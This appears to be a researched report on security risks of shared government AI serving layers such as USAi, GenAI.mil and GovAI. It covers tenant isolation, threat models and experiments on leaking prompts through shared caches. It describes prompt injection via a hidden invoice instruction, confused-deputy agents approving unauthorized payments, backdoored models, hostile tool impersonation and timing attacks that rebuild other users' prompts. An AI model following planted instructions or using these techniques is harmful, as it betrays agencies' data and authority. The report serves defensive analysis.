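# Security risks of AI serving layers shared by many agencies or agents

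## What a shared AI serving layer is and who runs one

A shared AI serving layer is the set of models, software, hardware and controls through which several parties use artificial intelligence. The parties may be government agencies, departments of a company, individual employees or automated programs. They send their requests to one service, which passes each request to a model and returns the answer, so none of them has to run its own model. Cloud companies have sold AI this way for some years, and since 2025 governments have been building their own layers. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings, purchasing and technology for other federal agencies, runs USAi, and the Defense Department runs GenAI.mil. Australia's federal government has GovAI.

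The main argument for sharing a serving layer is that it avoids duplicated work. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, told a webinar in October 2026 that agencies on their own spend months getting each AI product authorized and then run separate pilots that solve the same problems in different ways (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*). A shared platform does that work once, but the agencies then depend on it to keep their data and permissions separate. Security engineers use the word tenant for a party that should be kept separate from others in this way. Agencies, individual users within them, and deployed agents are all tenants. A deployed agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools.

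### The path of one request

Suppose a procurement officer at a small federal agency wants to check whether a supplier's invoice matches the contract and, if it doesn't, open a query in the finance system. Her agency has built an assistant for this on USAi's application programming interface (API).

An employee must log in to use USAi, which is open only from an approved government network within a participating agency, according to the notice it shows everyone else. GSA also requires its own staff to give more than one proof of identity and checks them against its own staff accounts, according to its June 2026 privacy impact assessment (GSA, 2026). The agency therefore keeps the staff directory, while the service behind the login is shared. An assistant identifies itself to USAi with an API key, which is a secret string. USAi's *API Documentation* lists chat request fields for the model,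 the messages and a few settings, but none for the person asking. Because USAi can identify only the key, the assistant has to keep track of which employee is making the request, and USAi asks developers to authenticate callers and enforce permissions before they send anything.

The gateway is the service between tenants and models that checks identity, routes requests, applies policy and keeps logs. On USAi, each tenant has its own list of permitted models, each API key is limited to three chat calls per second, and an agency can set a weekly budget per person. The rules differ by tenant, but the same system apparently enforces them all, since GSA lists a "USAi Core Platform" as the supplier of tenant services and API access. Separating tenants by software rules on shared equipment is called logical isolation, while physical isolation gives each tenant its own equipment. A single faulty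 rule can break logical isolation for every tenant at once, but under physical isolation the same fault affects only one tenant's machines.

The assistant now has to find the contract. Retrieval usually works by turning each document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetching the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. USAi offers the conversion into vectors as a common service, while the agency's application keeps the documents. The Pentagon instead uses a common search engine, GAMECHANGER, for policy documents. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, moved it to GenAI.mil in June 2026 to put it on a platform open to all employees. Open access is presumably the goal for policy documents, but a common index of contracts or personnel files would need a check on whether the person asking may read each passage it fetched.

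The retrieved text goes into the prompt with the invoice, and the model receives the instructions and the material as one run of text. If the supplier has hidden an instruction in the invoice, in white text on a white background, to mark it as approved, the model may follow it. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. USAi's developers are warned to treat uploaded files, web pages and tool results as untrusted, and not to assume that cleaning the text or formatting the prompt will prevent an injection.

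The prompt, now several pages long, goes to the inference engine, the software that runs the model and schedules many requests on the same processors. The engine first checks the prompt cache, which holds intermediate results from recent prompts. If the new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the engine skips that part of the work. This saves a lot of computation when an assistant opens every prompt with the same long instructions. All USAi models have caching. Entries last five minutes, and developers can turn the cache off for models on Amazon's Bedrock service but not on Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft's Azure. USAi documents the cache's lifetime but not whether a stored opening is shared within one key, within one agency or among all users. The scope matters because a cached prompt gets a faster response, and response time can be a side channel, an unintended signal that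 reveals secret data. Here, an outsider could infer that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

The engine then computes the answer. To produce each piece of text, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory. One read can serve many requests, so the engine groups requests into a batch, often from different tenants, and computes them together. Operators have good reason to do this. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that neither his department nor the industry has enough computing capacity (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). In a mixed batch, the officer's invoice is in the same memory as other tenants' prompts, and only the engine's bookkeeping ensures that each answer goes to the right tenant. Physical isolation at this step would require setting aside processors for one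 agency, and they would sit idle whenever its staff weren't using them. The "reserved capacity" on some price lists doesn't necessarily mean this kind of isolation. GovAI describes its own as a discount with priority at peak times and doesn't promise separate machines.

Suppose the model finds that the invoice exceeds the contract price. It writes a tool call, a structured request to open a query in the finance system, and the assistant's ordinary code carries it out. If the assistant uses one finance account for all its users, it can do anything that account can do, no matter who is asking. A hidden line in the invoice might then get it to approve a payment that the officer has no power to approve. Such a program has long been called a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its high privileges induces it to use them on his behalf. USAi advises developers to put hard limits in code, since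 a system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) will not reliably stop a forbidden action. The finance account belongs to the agency, so the damage at this step would stay within that agency. If the platform ran the tools itself and held their credentials, the damage would spread further.

Finally, the request leaves a record. USAi's rules of behavior allow authorized personnel to log, monitor and audit all inputs and outputs. By default, Australia's gateway records only the time, the model and the number of tokens (the chunks of text that models process). Investigators would want a log with the full text after an incident, but such a log is also a second copy of everything the tenants have typed.

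To keep the invoice from people who shouldn't see it, many parts had to work: the check on the key, the permissions on retrieved documents, the cache, the engine's bookkeeping, the limits on the finance account and the access rules on the log. Such parts make up the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The agency wrote the assistant, but most of the other parts belong to GSA or to a cloud company.

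### USAi

According to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*, the agency launched USAi in August 2025 as a free six-month trial and set up dedicated environments for partner agencies. In June 2026, more than 25 agencies were using it and GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. USAi's November 2026 documentation lists 27 language models from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, though a given tenant may see fewer.

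GSA does not define "dedicated environment" in that account, and the phrase could cover anything from a separate settings page to separate servers. Two other documents suggest that the separation is closer to separate settings. According to GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, encryption and access controls isolate agency data, so the isolation is logical. The privacy assessment of June 2026 describes GSA as a tenant of its own platform. Tenant administrators manage users and settings, while platform administrators above them have access to platform-level operations. GSA's tenancy also inherits security controls from the core platform. An agency therefore most likely gets its own users, configuration and logs on top of a common core. This benefits an agency too small to build such controls itself, but a flaw in the shared core would also reach that agency.

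GSA keeps the raw text of its own employees' prompts and responses for 30 days for troubleshooting, security monitoring and continuity of operations, then deletes or sanitizes it. It also keeps redacted prompts and responses for analytics and product improvement, but does not say for how long. Ordinary users can see their own prompts, support staff can see limited interaction data when an incident requires it, and security staff can see the audit logs. The 30-day limit applies only to GSA's tenancy. Under the trial policy, other agencies were each responsible for their own interaction data, and their administrators had access to the logs for "a limited period of time" before the system deleted them automatically. The limit also does not cover data exported from the platform. If an agency exports its logs to an analytics system, that system needs its own privacy review and retention schedule.

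USAi's free trial is over. MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi* reports that GSA's website began listing a charge on September 1, 2026, in line with a plan in GSA's 2027 budget to recover its costs. In October, USAi's *Partnerships* page still described the paid service as "coming soon", with rates to follow. By November 25, GSA's *Buy SI* listed the price as "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs" and the service as open to all federal agencies, but still gave no amount. (SI stands for super intelligence, the term that a September 2026 presidential order tells federal agencies to use instead of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.) The new pricing has a small bearing on security. Caching can lower processing costs, so an agency that pays for its own usage has a reason to leave the cache on even where it could turn it off.

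GSA has also published two statements about who can read the prompts, and they appear to conflict. In the trial privacy policy, it assures users that the vendors of the underlying models have no access to prompts, responses or uploaded documents. In the June 2026 assessment, it lists "AI Service Providers" among the parties with whom it may share information. These providers receive prompt and response content for model processing, under contracts that rule out training on government data. In a second table in the same assessment, GSA lists "AI Model Providers" as performing inference, the computation that produces an answer.

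Most of the discrepancy disappears if "service provider" means the company that runs the machines and "vendor" means the company that trained the model. USAi reaches its models through Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure. The machines running a model need the prompt in readable form, so a company that runs them, such as Amazon or Microsoft, must handle it, but a company that trained the model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, doesn't need to receive it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the customer's account and the account behind the Bedrock service as separate, which fits this reading. However, AWS is describing its own product, and its description covers only one of the three clouds.

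Google trains Gemini and owns Vertex AI, so if USAi serves Gemini from there, as it almost certainly does, the vendor and the host are the same company. The assurance can then hold only for the people at Google who develop models, not for those who run its cloud. The term "AI Model Providers" is also hard to reconcile with the assurance, unless GSA chose the words loosely. The documents differ in scope, since the policy covers a trial that has ended and the assessment covers GSA's own use. The two statements can therefore be reconciled for Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, on a plausible reading that GSA has not spelled out, but for Google only in a narrower sense. An agency deciding what its staff may paste into USAi would do better to rely on the assessment, according to which a company outside the government processes the text and the main safeguard GSA lists against misuse is a contract.

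### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to about three million service members, civilians and contractors. The portal offered Google's Gemini first. OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models followed on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

GenAI.mil is by a wide margin the largest of the three platforms, though reports of its user numbers conflict. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.2 million users in April. On September 22, deputy undersecretary James Mazol said 1.7 million people had ever used it, about half a million of them almost daily, according to Harper. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave that higher figure, also citing a senior official. Both figures cannot be right if they count the same thing, since the users in one week cannot outnumber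 everyone who has ever used the platform. Mazol's number may have been out of date, because Military Times had already reported "more than 1.7 million" three weeks earlier, when ChatGPT arrived on the platform. The 1.7 million figure has more sources and is safer to use, perhaps as a minimum.

The number of custom agents is even less certain. A senior official put it at 100,000 in the spring, the department cited "hundreds of thousands" within the first six months, and ExecutiveGov reported more than 100,000 in November. Growth might explain the rise but not the later drop, so the record supports only about "more than 100,000". Even that is a lot for a security team to oversee. Members of the workforce built these agents to help with their own jobs, and each one is a tenant in the sense used here, with permissions that somebody should keep within limits.

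GenAI.mil is accredited at Impact Level 5, a Defense Department cloud standard that covers sensitive but unclassified information. The Navy has made the platform mandatory for work with such information but applies a tighter rule that forbids personal and health information on it. Mazol said the department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government environment and does not train its public or commercial models. This assurance covers the platform's outer boundary, but not how one command, or one employee's agent, is separated from another inside it. The impact level alone does not establish that separation either. When the Department of War launched the platform, it advertised that Gemini checks its answers against Google Search. This makes the answers more reliable, but it also brings text from the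 open web, which anyone can write, into prompts on a military system.

### GovAI

Australia offers its agencies both designs. With GovAI Hosting, each agency gets its own Azure subscription or Amazon account, with security settings already in place, and builds what it likes there. GovAI describes these environments as isolated from each other. It encrypts the data, logs all administrative actions and blocks unrestricted access to the internet. Each agency manages its own cloud resources, and GovAI sets the default security policies.

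The Model Brokerage is a shared gateway and does not give agencies an environment. Every agency's application calls the same address, and the Brokerage authenticates the call, checks permissions and routes it to a model on Azure or Bedrock. The answer returns the same way. An application needs a valid API key and must call from an IP address that GovAI has registered in advance, so a stolen key is of little use from anywhere else. GovAI promises that the service neither retains prompts nor uses them for training. It also advertises full logging of all API calls, but the default log holds only metadata, not prompts. An agency that wants a fuller record for its auditors can ask for one. By November 2026 GovAI was listing a gateway service named AI Model Access beside Hosting, apparently the Brokerage under a new name.

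According to GovAI's descriptions of June 2026, its Hosting service, which provides separate environments, took less sensitive data than its Brokerage, which is a gateway. The Hosting sandbox accepted only synthetic and public data, and a second environment, for material up to "Official: Sensitive", was still going through its security assessment. The Brokerage already ran on assessed infrastructure that supports PROTECTED, a higher marking. The permitted data level therefore reflected how far the security assessments had progressed, not how well each service separates its tenants. The amount to assess may also have mattered, since a gateway does one job and an empty cloud account can hold almost anything.

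The isolation in Hosting is also limited. An agency's own account holds its documents, code and logs, but its application can call a model through Azure OpenAI or Bedrock, the same managed services that the Brokerage uses. The cloud company then controls the cache, the batch and the processor. An agency in Hosting therefore doesn't share its gateway, retrieval or log, but it may share as much of the later steps as an agency using the Brokerage. Hosting and the Brokerage both leave content filters and guardrails to the agencies, as USAi largely does for applications built on its API. GovAI restricts both services to use cases that it classes as low-risk.

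## Who could attack a shared layer, and what each attacker could reach

An Australian agency that moves from the Model Brokerage to its own Hosting account shuts out some possible attackers but remains exposed to others. Security engineers use a threat model to work out which are which. They specify who the attacker is, what the attacker can already do when the attack begins, and what counts as success. They then reason about which parts of the system the attacker could reach from there, so a threat model can describe an attack that nobody has yet carried out.

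The table applies this reasoning to six attackers on a layer like USAi. In the last column, an agency's "own system" means its own gateway, logs, credentials and processors, which is more separation than GovAI Hosting offers.

| Attacker | Can see | Can alter or stop | Would lack if every agency ran its own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant with a valid key | Its own answers and their timing, which may reveal that someone else sent a similar prompt | Can slow, reroute or block other tenants' requests | All reach into other agencies; colleagues within one agency could still do this to each other |
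| An outsider who writes text that an agent will read | Nothing directly, only what the agent can be induced to send out | The agent's actions, within the agent's permissions | Very little: only the spread to other agencies through common tools, indexes or memory |
| A compromised agent | Its prompts, and the files and tools it may read | Whatever its permissions allow, plus whatever it can get a more privileged agent to do | Access to other agencies' agents, and to tools and accounts held in common |
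| An insider at the platform operator | Every tenant's prompts, answers, tool calls and logs, and any credentials that pass through | Models, routes, answers and usage records; can switch the service off | Reach across agencies; each agency's own administrators would have these powers over its system |
| A supplier of models or software | Whatever its component handles, if the component can send data out | The model's behavior, or the machine itself through a malicious file or update | Nothing, if the agencies all buy from that supplier |
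| A thief of the gateway's credentials | Whatever the stolen accounts can read | Whatever those accounts can change; can also use up quotas and budgets | The other agencies' accounts, each of which would need its own theft |

Separate systems would help most against another tenant, and hardly at all against hostile text or a bad supplier.

*Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who is an ordinary tenant with a valid key and can only send requests. The attacker has no access to the victim's credentials and no control over the gateway's settings, and its prompts contain nothing malicious. The target is LiteLLM, a gateway program that organizations such as the University of Minnesota use to give teams separate keys and budgets. When a deployment (one running copy of a model) returns errors, LiteLLM stops sending it requests for a few seconds. This pause applies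 to all tenants, which normally keeps them from hitting a fault that another tenant has already found.

The attacker first uses up its own per-minute allowance, then sends one more request that names a deployment the victim relies on. LiteLLM rejects the request without contacting that deployment, but its failure handling still records the rejection against the deployment and takes the deployment out of use for everyone. Two such requests were enough to push a victim off both of its usual deployments and onto a fallback. If the victim's rules keep its data in one region and the fallback is in another, the victim must break its rules or go without service. In a second version, the attacker stays within its allowance but sends enough traffic to exceed a deployment's own limit, and the deployment stays out of use after the overload ends. The first version works only if the attacker knows the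 deployments' internal identifiers, which the researchers supplied. A response header can reveal an identifier, but the study did not measure how hard it would be to collect the right ones.

Neither attack lets one tenant read another's data. That risk comes mainly from side channels in the cache and processor, which researchers have measured directly.

An outsider has no key and has to act through an agent. One example is the supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice. The procurement officer's assistant would read that invoice whether it ran on a private server or on USAi, but sharing affects how far the instruction can spread afterwards. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "cascading infection", in which planted text makes each agent that reads it pass the attack on to the agents it deals with. The report is a framework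 written by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, for Australia's industry department.

A compromised agent has an advantage over the outsider because it has already logged in. It can also start a confused-deputy attack by asking an agent with more permissions to act for it. Reid and colleagues think language models are especially prone to being misused this way, since developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. How much this matters on GenAI.mil depends on which of the platform's custom agents can call one another.

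An application's encrypted connection usually ends at the gateway, so an insider at the operator can read prompts, tool calls, credentials and responses, according to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026). A dishonest operator could switch to a cheaper model, hide a fallback, change an answer or invent usage, and the application would still receive a normal-looking reply. A government platform that passes on its costs has less motive to substitute a cheaper model, so altered tool calls are the greater worry there. If an insider changed "open a query" to "approve payment", the agency's assistant would carry out the altered call with the agency's credentials.

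Insiders include the cloud company's employees as well as the operator's staff. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, groups cloud employees with application developers because either may be able to change configuration files or the model itself. It also lists missing logs as a separate threat, because they let someone act undetected. On a shared layer the operator often keeps the log, so an agency that suspects the operator's staff may have to ask the operator for the evidence.

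A supplier can compromise a model before an agency signs a contract. In one scenario in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), an employee of a model provider adds a backdoor to the training data and deletes the evidence after training. The model then passes ordinary quality checks and misbehaves only when a particular phrase appears, so a customer who doesn't know the phrase cannot detect the backdoor. Running the model in a private server room doesn't help, because the backdoor is in the model itself. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) identifies three possible attackers even when people run models on their own computers: another program under the same user account, another client of the same service, and a model provider who delivers a malformed file. The paper covers consumer software, which is only loosely comparable to an agency's servers, but each of these attackers has a counterpart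 inside a single agency.

A thief who steals a tenant's API key gets only that tenant's access. Stealing the gateway's own credentials gives the thief access to the cloud accounts that run the models and, if the platform operates tools for its tenants, the accounts behind those tools. Reid and colleagues warn that when several parties act through one service account, the records cannot link an action to the party responsible. A thief who uses that account can be hard to trace for the same reason.

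### What two published threat models assume

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common authority governs the agents that interact in them. Under "singular governance", one organization controls every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under "federated governance", several organizations deploy agents under common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from an intermediary. In "open environments", there are no common rules, and it is safest to assume that any other agent may be hostile.

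An organization in this scheme can be as small as a team, so the tiers fit a government platform well. Agents of one agency are under singular governance. If one agency's agent called another's through USAi, the arrangement would be federated, with GSA as the intermediary. An assistant that reads invoices written by suppliers' agents is in the open tier, unless the suppliers have accepted common terms. One assistant can therefore be in two or three tiers during a single task, and controls that are sufficient in one tier may not be sufficient in another.

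The tiers determine who can fix a problem. An organization that controls every agent can make them all keep compatible logs. In a federation, each participant keeps its own records, and nobody can reconstruct an incident until the participants combine them. An agency also can't take back a payment or a file on its own once it has gone to another agency. The framework's proposed remedies for such problems are a common identity system, a common tamper-evident log and monitoring of the whole population of agents. These would give defenders a view that no single agency has, but they would also add to the trusted computing base. According to the framework, agents in open environments could attack or capture the infrastructure that verifies them.

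The framework covers only failures that arise between two or more agents, and it excludes cases in which a human party breaks the agreed rules, such as an agency that cheats. When a vendor runs the model, the framework also counts the vendor and the customer as jointly deploying one agent. That is reasonable for the framework's own purpose, but it treats the operator, the cloud company and the inference engine as parts of that agent, so the analysis leaves out most of what the insider in the table could do.

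*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares four protocols, the technical rules by which agents communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents hand tasks to each other. Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats, and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives each agent a cryptographic identity that no central authority issues. The paper rates twelve weaknesses for each protocol, four each in setup, operation and updating. For each weakness, it examines whether the protocol requires the relevant safeguard, makes it optional or lacks it, and how far an attack could spread.

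MCP and Agora rate worst in the running stage. MCP does not tie a tool's name to the tool's provider, and Agora does not require integrity checks on the documents that agents negotiate over. A2A rates better because its access tokens limit what a compromised agent can reach. ANP's identities protect it well against impersonation but less well against bad software downstream. At every stage, each protocol has at least one weakness rated above low.

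The comparison assumes three sources of threat (malicious people, compromised agents and accidents) but deliberately leaves their skills, motives and resources unspecified. This keeps the ratings comparable across protocols, but it also means that they don't distinguish a malicious employee from an intelligence service. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, more specifically names malicious developers, supply-chain attackers and insiders, and includes states and organized groups only as a possibility.

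An agency would want both the framework and the protocol comparison. Reid and colleagues' framework helps it see which problems it has the authority to fix, and Anbiaee and colleagues' comparison shows which safeguards it must add because the protocol doesn't require them. Neither covers the cache, the batch or the processor, where tenants are closest together.

### Whether sharing concentrates the risk

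The usual objection to a shared layer is that one breach reaches everyone. A small calculation, using only invented numbers, shows what this objection depends on.

Suppose twenty agencies each run their own system, and each system has an independent 5% chance of a breach in a given year. On average, one agency is breached a year (20 × 0.05). The chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance that all twenty are breached in the same year is 0.05²⁰, or roughly one in 10²⁶.

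Now suppose the agencies share one system. Its operator can afford better security, so the chance of a breach is only 2% a year, though any breach reaches all twenty agencies. The expected number of agency breaches falls to 0.4 a year, but the chance of losing all twenty at once is now 2%.

Whether separate systems or a shared one is better depends on how harm grows with the number of agencies breached. If twenty breaches are exactly twenty times as bad as one, the shared system has the lower expected harm, at 0.4 units a year compared with 1 for the separate systems. But harm can grow faster than that, because agencies can cover for one that is offline but not when all of them are, and a thief with twenty agencies' records can match them against each other. If harm grows with the square of the number of agencies, the expected harm is about 2 units a year for the separate systems and 8 for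 the shared one. Ratings that multiply likelihood by impact can miss this difference. On the three-point scales that Anbiaee and colleagues use, a rare catastrophe (1 × 3) and a frequent nuisance (3 × 1) both count as medium risks.

The one-in-10²⁶ figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if a breach at one agency makes a breach at the others no more likely. That isn't true if all twenty run the same software. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone exploits a flaw common to all twenty systems, and the rest of each agency's 5% risk comes from causes specific to that agency.

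| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Expected agency breaches a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, independent risks | 1.0 | 64% | about 1 in 10²⁶ |
| Separate systems, 2% chance of a common flaw | 1.0 | 47% | 2% |
| Separate systems, all risk from common flaws | 1.0 | 5% | 5% |
| One shared system | 0.4 | 2% | 2% |

Once flaws common to all the separate systems account for two-fifths of each agency's risk, those systems are as likely as the shared one to fail all at once, and they also have more ordinary breaches. If common flaws account for all of the risk, the separate systems are worse on every measure in the table.

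There are good reasons to expect some dependence. Twenty agencies that each bought their own AI would probably rent it from the same few clouds that USAi and GovAI use now. Gaire and colleagues observe that because MCP standardizes how models reach tools, an attacker can reuse one successful exploit against many implementations. The models may also fail in the same ways. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The test measured mistakes rather than breaches, so the 60% cannot go into the table, but it suggests that buying from different vendors gives less protection against attacks on the model than one might hope.

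However, the rows with common flaws probably overstate the risk of separate systems. An attacker who can exploit the same flaw in twenty agencies' systems still has to find each system and break in before the agency patches it. If half the agencies patch in time, the flaw leads to ten breaches instead of twenty. A shared operator patches once for all agencies, but they are all exposed until it does.

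The shared system's 2% yearly chance of a breach could be too high or too low. It may be too high because it assumes that every breach reaches all tenants, and the theft of one tenant's key should not. It may be too low because attackers choose their targets, and a layer that holds twenty agencies' prompts is worth far more effort to them than a system that holds one agency's. Sharing results in fewer expected breaches as long as the shared system's yearly chance stays below 5%. It reduces the chance that all agencies are breached at once only if the separate systems have enough in common.

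Threat models cannot replace the invented 5% and 2% with real rates. Anbiaee and colleagues say they based their likelihood ratings on protocol designs and expert judgment because the protocols are too new for incident data. They ran one experiment, in which a payment assistant could see two MCP servers, one legitimate and one hostile, that offered a tool with the same name. The attacker could publish a server but could not break into machines, defeat encryption or intercept traffic. When the assistant took the first match, it called the hostile tool in all 100 trials if the hostile server was listed first, and in none if it was listed second. When the attacker copied the legitimate tool's description and the assistant broke ties at random, it called the hostile tool in 52 of 100 trials, about what chance would produce. These results show that the mix-up can happen under rules a developer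 might plausibly choose, but the rates come from the rules the experimenters set.

Estimating how often attacks succeed would require incident data, which Reid and colleagues describe as scarce. Public databases include only harms that have become public, and concern for reputation keeps organizations from reporting less visible failures they discover internally. Even a complete list of incidents would not be enough, because it would leave out failed attacks.

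## Experiments on leaks through a shared prompt cache

Experiments can provide some of the information missing from incident reports, because researchers count failed attacks as well as successful ones. Several groups have attacked prompt caches on test servers by acting as another tenant, sending requests and timing the answers.

### How an engine recognizes a repeated opening

A language model first processes the whole prompt and computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer. It then writes the answer one token at a time, using the keys and values of all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. A token's keys and values depend only on the model, the token itself and the tokens before it, so two prompts that open with the same words have the same keys and values up to the first difference. An engine that has kept these from the first prompt can reuse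 them for the second instead of recomputing them.

Caching a prompt's opening makes the first token of the answer arrive much sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports timings for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, run on one Nvidia A100 processor with the inference engine vLLM. With an opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds if the engine had to compute the opening and 32.8 milliseconds if the cache already held it. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. The gap was even wider with a different engine on an Apple M4 chip, so the effect isn't peculiar to vLLM.

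To find stored openings quickly, vLLM cuts each prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and labels each block with a hash, a short number computed from the text that practically no other text will produce. The first block's label is

h₀ = H(block 0)

and each later label also takes in the one before it:

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

Two prompts get the same label for a block only if they are identical up to the end of that block. Prompts that first differ at token 1,990 still have 124 matching blocks, while prompts that first differ at token 5 have none. SGLang, another widely used engine, stores prompt openings in a tree and can match them token by token.

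The formulas contain no term for the tenant, so if two agencies send the same first 16 tokens, the engine computes the same label for both and reuses the first agency's block for the second. This reuse makes sharing efficient. The second agency never sees the stored numbers, but it gets its answer sooner.

### What a fast answer gives away

Suppose the procurement officer's assistant puts every request into a fixed form that begins with the supplier's name and the contract number. Someone at another agency who knows the form can fill in a supplier's name, send it and measure only how long the first token takes to arrive. A fast answer suggests that somebody has recently sent the same form with the same name, while a slow one means that nobody has or that the cache entry has since expired.

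Each such test gives only a yes or a no, so an attacker who wants to rebuild an unknown prompt has to string many together, guessing the next piece, keeping the guess that matches and continuing from there. The number of guesses needed depends on how much the attacker must guess at once. Addagada calculates that a 16-token block has about 10⁸³ possible contents if the model's vocabulary has 152,000 tokens. Real language is far more predictable than this assumes, so the figure overstates the protection, though free text in large blocks is probably still out of reach. Large blocks protect forms much less. If only an eight-digit account number is missing from a known form, 10⁸ possibilities remain, and an attacker who only wants to know whether one particular number has come up needs a single request, provided the timing signal is clear.

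Some details are easy to guess even without a form. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) ran a detector of personal information over four collections of prompts. It flagged 19% to 76% of the prompts, depending on the collection. Given the rest of the prompt, a small language model could fill in the hidden detail in 23% to 52.5% of the flagged prompts. The 76% figure probably exaggerates the danger, because it comes from a collection of training instructions in which the researchers' own example of personal information is a request to summarize an article about Barack Obama's visit to Berlin.

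### Rebuilding prompts on a test server

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, showed that an ordinary user could rebuild other users' prompts almost word for word. They tested their attack, PromptPeek, against SGLang running Llama2-13B on one 80 GB A100. The attacker has no access to the server but knows the engine's default scheduling rules and how the model divides text into tokens. It also runs its own language model to propose likely next tokens.

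PromptPeek relies on the order in which the attacker's own requests come back, rather than directly measuring the time to the first token. SGLang's scheduler moves requests with the longest stored opening to the front of the queue, so a correct guess overtakes the wrong ones.

The researchers tried this on 1,333 prompts from three collections: commercial templates with blanks to fill in, role descriptions ("I want you to act as ..."), and plain instructions. The ranges in the table run from the easiest collection to the hardest.

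| What the attacker already knew | Success rate as reported | Rebuilt completely | Guesses per token | Guesses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt | 95% | 81% | 126–212 | 1,502–4,843 |
| The template, but not the user's input | 99% | 99% | 50–132 | 948–3,115 |
| The input and the answer, but not the template | 98% | about 94% | 18–59 | 1,298–4,641 |

The reported rates include prompts that the attacker recovered only in part, so the first rate is well above the share recovered in full. An attacker with no prior knowledge fully recovered only 56 of the 180 commercial templates, because the templates' odd symbols and typing errors made the next token hard to predict. Even partial recovery can do harm, as when the attacker recovered only the monthly income and a list of regular expenses from one long financial template.

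The number of guesses per token also varied widely around these averages. When the attacker knew part of the prompt, more than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few took thousands. The token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. In a form for calculating body mass index, the attacker recovered the user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests in total.

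Wu and colleagues repeated the test on Llama3-8B with the 153 role descriptions and rebuilt every one at all three levels of knowledge. This model stores its keys and values more compactly, so the victim's entry stays in memory longer and the attacker has more time to guess.

The test conditions favored the attacker. Only one other user was sending prompts when the researchers counted guesses, and everything ran on a single local machine. A commercial cloud spreads requests over many processors, and the attacker learns something from a guess only if it reaches the processor that holds the victim's cache entry. Wu and colleagues left that problem for later work. They note that some serving systems already send each request to wherever a matching opening is stored, which would solve the problem for the attacker.

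Two attacks from 2024, EarlyBird and InputSnatch, rely on response times. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists EarlyBird with an 89% success rate at about 113 requests per token. EarlyBird needed an engine that matches single tokens, and vLLM has since removed the setting that allowed this, according to Addagada. Under realistic limits on requests and time, InputSnatch recovered disease names from medical prompts in 62% of cases but symptom descriptions in only 13.5%. This gap is expected, since diseases come from a fairly short list and symptoms don't. InputSnatch's rates for legal questions, 43% to 100%, came from another type of cache, which returns a finished answer to any question similar enough to an earlier one. Ranking the three attacks by success rate makes little sense because they recover different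 things from different starting knowledge.

### Noise, load and rate limits

On a busy server, answers can be slow for many reasons unrelated to the cache. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured how much these delays hide the cache's timing signal. The tests used a live vLLM server with real users, running a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters on a small Nvidia machine. Abu Bakar added artificial background users in steps and timed cached and uncached versions of the same test prompts.

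The main measure was Cohen's d, the gap between the two average times divided by their typical spread. It was 0.78 with only the server's ordinary traffic and fell to 0.21 with two background users. Increasing the number to eight made no further statistically detectable difference. On a setup with two processors, four background users reduced Cohen's d from 3.42 to 0.51. Two small trials with SGLang were inconclusive.

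Another series of 120 runs measured the chance that a randomly chosen uncached answer is slower than a randomly chosen cached one, where 50% would mean no signal. The chance was 65% in ordinary traffic, 53% when background requests overlapped about three-fifths of the test, and 57% when they overlapped nearly all of it. Fluctuation in the number of simultaneous requests predicted a weak signal better than the amount of overlap did, so uneven traffic may hide the signal better than heavy traffic.

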